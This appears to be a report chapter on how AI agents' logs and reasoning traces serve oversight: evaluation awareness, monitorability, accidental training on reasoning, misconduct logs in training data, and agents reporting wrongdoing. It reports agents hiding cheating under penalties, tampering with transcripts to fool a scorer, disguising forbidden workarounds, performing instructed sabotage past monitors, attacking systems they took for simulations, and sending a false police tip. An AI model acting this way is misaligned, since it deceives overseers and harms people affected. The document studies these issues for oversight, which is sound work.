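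An agent's reaction may also leave no trace in its log. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internal calculations of six open models. In each model they found a pattern that separated test questions from ordinary chats, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then gave the models 1,000 questions from an honesty test, three times each. For each model, an AI judge found no sign in at least 93.9% of outputs that the model had recognised a test, and the internal pattern barely predicted which outputs would contain such a sign.

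It is less clear how much the internal pattern matters. Test questions and ordinary chats also differ in style, and the pattern may partly reflect that difference. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found a similar distinction in 35 open models, but changing a model's behavior required strong interventions at several points inside it.

### Tests and ordinary work

The largest comparison of simulated and real work is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents and had two models redo the last step of each with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure was 0.76% in the original work, which a mixture of models had done.

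Astra also received 34 flags for serious misconduct, compared with 73 for Sol. It still had about 57% fewer flags when OpenAI counted only tasks where neither model's reasoning showed awareness of a test. That is encouraging, but Heidari and colleagues' results suggest that the models could have recognised some of those tasks as tests without writing so. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for three days, found written awareness of testing in 41–51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

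Logs of ordinary work are probably better evidence of how an agent usually behaves than logs of tests, which is a modest argument for recording every run. If a company logs everything, the agent can't infer from the existence of a log that a particular run is special, but it might infer this from an announced inspection.

Telling the agent about the log has little benefit. OpenAI found that telling Astra its reasoning was monitored could make it shorten that reasoning disproportionately, and that a monitor reading only the reasoning then occasionally missed misconduct. The furniture maker could rerun old invoices with and without a mention of the log, but serious failures may be too rare to show a difference. At the rates in OpenAI's simulation, 10,000 runs would produce about six serious flags with Astra and 13 with Sol, so only a developer or a very large operator could reliably detect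 a small change.

Mistaking a real situation for a test can also make an AI system behave worse. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tested Astra for OpenAI, noted that other companies' models had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a rare example of AI systems acting on an expectation that their logs would be read. They had read a paper about their test and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, though OpenAI was not using a scorer that read transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their data expressed clear interest in tampering with the transcripts, and some succeeded in small ways. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to fool the scorer, not a person. They also showed no apparent interest in disguising their reasoning, although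 a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too.

### How a penalty can remove the words and leave the act

Training can have a more lasting effect. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring text and actions more likely. If the grader also reads the reasoning trace, its wording affects the score.

Suppose the furniture maker's vendor trains its purchasing agent by awarding ten points for every invoice paid on time. Checking a sender's identity takes time, so an agent that checks pays 60% of invoices on time, while one that skips the check pays 90% on time. The vendor then deducts five points for skipping the check. The table shows the average score under two versions of that penalty, using invented figures.

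| What the agent does | No penalty | Penalty if the trace mentions skipping | Penalty if a separate record shows skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the sender | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Skips the check and writes that it did | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Skips the check and doesn't mention it | 9 | 9 | 4 |

Without a penalty, training rewards skipping the check whether or not the agent mentions it. Once the grader penalises mentioning it, doing the check scores higher than openly skipping it, so the agent's conduct may improve at first. But its attempts vary, and some will skip the check without mentioning it. These score highest, so training makes them more common, even if the agent never planned to deceive anyone. The vendor then sees fewer mentions of skipped checks in the log but faces the same risk of fraud.

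A penalty based on a separate record of the check avoids this problem, because staying silent no longer raises the score. On these figures, the record would have to catch more than 60% of the skipped checks. Below that, skipping would still score better on average.

In *CoT Monitoring*, Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI report that coding agents found more complex ways to cheat as training continued, and that checking by hand was unlikely to keep up. They had another model read the agents' reasoning and actions. According to OpenAI's summary, this monitor was very good at spotting agents that tried to get round a program's tests instead of fixing the program. The next step was to penalise whatever the monitor found. Ezell and colleagues describe the result as showing that strong penalties for reasoning about cheating can lead models to hide the undesirable behaviour.

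*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) argues that models often have to write out the steps of a difficult task because they cannot do all the work internally, which gives people something useful to read. The paper calls this advantage "fragile" because training can change what a model writes, and new designs may let models do more without writing anything.

### Accidental grading

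Developers that try not to grade reasoning have sometimes graded it by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of reasoning traces to the system that assigns rewards. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time.

OpenAI built software to look for similar errors in its own training and found some. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of training attempts. OpenAI found no clear effect on the grader's scores or on how well a monitor could understand the model's reasoning.

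Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees that the damage was probably small, but says OpenAI's measurements could miss a narrow change. Suppose a model mentioned wanting power in one in a thousand affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those. The model might learn to leave out that subject while its general readability score stayed the same. The reviewer estimates a roughly 3% chance that the training suppressed evidence of this kind. The reviewer also notes that the scale of OpenAI's training is a commercial secret, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how much effect a weak penalty could have.

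### What happened with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has a policy of keeping reasoning traces away from the automated graders used in training. The company is "fairly confident" that Astra's training involved no significant direct grading of its reasoning, but still reports a substantial fall in how much a monitor can learn from Astra's traces.

One OpenAI test measures whether a model can follow odd instructions about its own reasoning, such as writing it entirely in lower case. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. The test can't show that Astra disguises its reasoning when nobody asks it to, but people have less reason to trust a trace that a model can easily reshape.

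Astra's traces were less readable than Sol's mostly because they were shorter, and some were almost empty. The gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces, but a few differences remained. In one set of health questions, deliberately changing the question shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons it gave in its traces seemed unrelated to the change. In some coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol more openly called it a way round the rule. OpenAI doesn't regard this as necessarily deliberate, but an investigator would still have difficulty recognising the workaround from Astra's description.

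There is some dispute over why Astra has greater control over its traces. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's design performs part of its reasoning without putting it into words, and that OpenAI researchers accused the publication that broke the story of causing undue alarm. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the design isn't the reason. It found that this control grew during training, along with Astra's ability to complete tasks without written reasoning.

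Redwood's review describes two less direct pressures that any developer can face. Training a model on its final answers can change how it reasons, and a model trained on an earlier model's outputs may pick up that model's habits. Keeping reasoning traces away from graders therefore removes only one cause of misleading reasoning.

Monitors do better when they can also see what an agent does. OpenAI told Astra to carry out hidden sabotage in a simulated copy of OpenAI's systems. A strict monitor designed for that test, with access to both the reasoning and the actions, caught nearly every successful attempt. Monitors that saw only the reasoning did much worse. OpenAI's normal monitoring system sometimes didn't rate the sabotage as urgent enough to call security staff.

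OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests like this one, in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. But The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, as "deeply worried by the trend of decreasing CoT monitorability". The practical lesson for operators is to keep reasoning traces where they can get them, but to rely on tool calls and outside records to establish what happened.

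### Keeping traces without training on them

Storing or reading a reasoning trace does not change the model that produced it unless somebody uses the trace in training. A law that required firms to keep traces would therefore not, by itself, make agents' reasoning less informative, though a law that required developers to eliminate suspicious reasoning might well do so.

Some forms of training on traces are easy to overlook. The furniture maker's vendor might pick last year's tidiest logs as examples for its next agent. The new agent would then learn from traces with unusually few admissions of doubt or error, even though nobody had penalised such admissions. A button that let customers mark down reasoning they disliked could have the same effect if the vendor used the ratings in training.

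A harder case is when engineers read a trace, find that the agent is cheating, and fix the task that allowed it, because the log has then influenced training. But the fix removes the benefit of cheating whether or not the agent admits to it, so it puts much less pressure on the agent to stay silent than penalizing what it wrote would.

A workable rule would let developers use reasoning traces to investigate misconduct and penalise it if the agent's actions confirmed it, but would bar them from using the traces in automatic scoring or to select training examples. Developers would also have to record which graders could see the reasoning. An auditor could check this from the training settings without reading anyone's email. The accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that developers need software to check compliance as well as a written policy.

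This would require developers to give up an easy way to correct their models and to tolerate traces that contain alarming or embarrassing remarks. They may also be less willing to show those traces to customers.

### Published logs as training data

Language models learn from public text, so a published log of an agent's misconduct could end up in the training data of later agents. There is some evidence that training on such accounts affects a model's behaviour. In early 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model on invented documents claiming that Claude tended to cheat on its tasks. The documents contained no demonstrations of cheating, but the model became more likely to flatter users and reason deceptively, and occasionally tried to overwrite the tests used to check its code. Standard further training removed the most serious behaviour, but subtler effects remained.

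A case closer to published logs came to light a few months later. Anthropic found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes repeated details of a fictional scenario from an experiment on models that deceive their trainers. Anthropic had published transcripts of that experiment, and it concluded that those transcripts had entered the model's training data.

The opposite effect also seems possible. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained fairly small models from scratch on different mixtures of text. Adding documents about AI systems behaving badly increased misaligned answers, while adding documents about AI systems behaving well reduced them from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

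These experiments mostly used large numbers of documents written for the experiments, so they can't show how much harm a few hundred genuine transcripts would do. Developers also filter their data and train their models further before release. The risk seems real but manageable, and it hardly applies to the furniture maker's log, which is mostly routine invoices and should stay private for other reasons.

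Keeping transcripts out of training data matters more when they contain long passages in which agents justify breaking rules, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Investigators could give researchers controlled access to the full transcripts and publish a shorter account that also explains how people discovered and stopped the misconduct. Anything published in full could carry a standard marker so that developers can exclude it from training data. The marker works only if developers look for it, and journalists who quote a transcript will usually omit it.

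### Telling a person

For an agent, candour could also include alerting someone to misconduct by other agents. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack and found between three and six (less than 0.5%) in which an agent considered alerting people or otherwise reporting what was happening. None of those agents did so. The search relied on AI and may have missed some cases, but even several times as many would be a small share of the transcripts.

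The agents stayed silent even when they recognised wrongdoing. Many wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data, calling it social engineering.

According to an AI analysis of the few relevant transcripts, some agents reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. One noted that there was no user to notify. These agents did not then look for another way to report. At least one agent raised the alarm on the agents' own message board, as if the board were the proper authority.

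Agents may be more willing to consult people when someone seems to be available. In the UK institute's simulated cyber tests, Astra often (81%) tried to ask the user's permission for certain actions. But it sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages, and in some of those cases its reasoning identified the replies as automated. This is only indirect evidence that a reporting channel would help, because asking permission for one's own action is different from reporting another agent.

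Such a channel would be easy to try. The furniture maker could give its purchasing agent a tool that messages a named employee, and tell it to use the tool when another agent or an email seems to be steering it outside its instructions. The messages should go to the firm and not directly to outside authorities, because one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. If the agent raised an alert in 1% of its 10,000 yearly runs, the employee would get about two a week. At 10%, the employee would get about twenty a week and might stop reading them.

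The vendor could occasionally plant a forged email to check whether the agent uses the tool, though the agent might recognise the test. The vendor would also have to reward correct alerts in training. If it only penalised false alarms, the agent would score best by never raising an alert.
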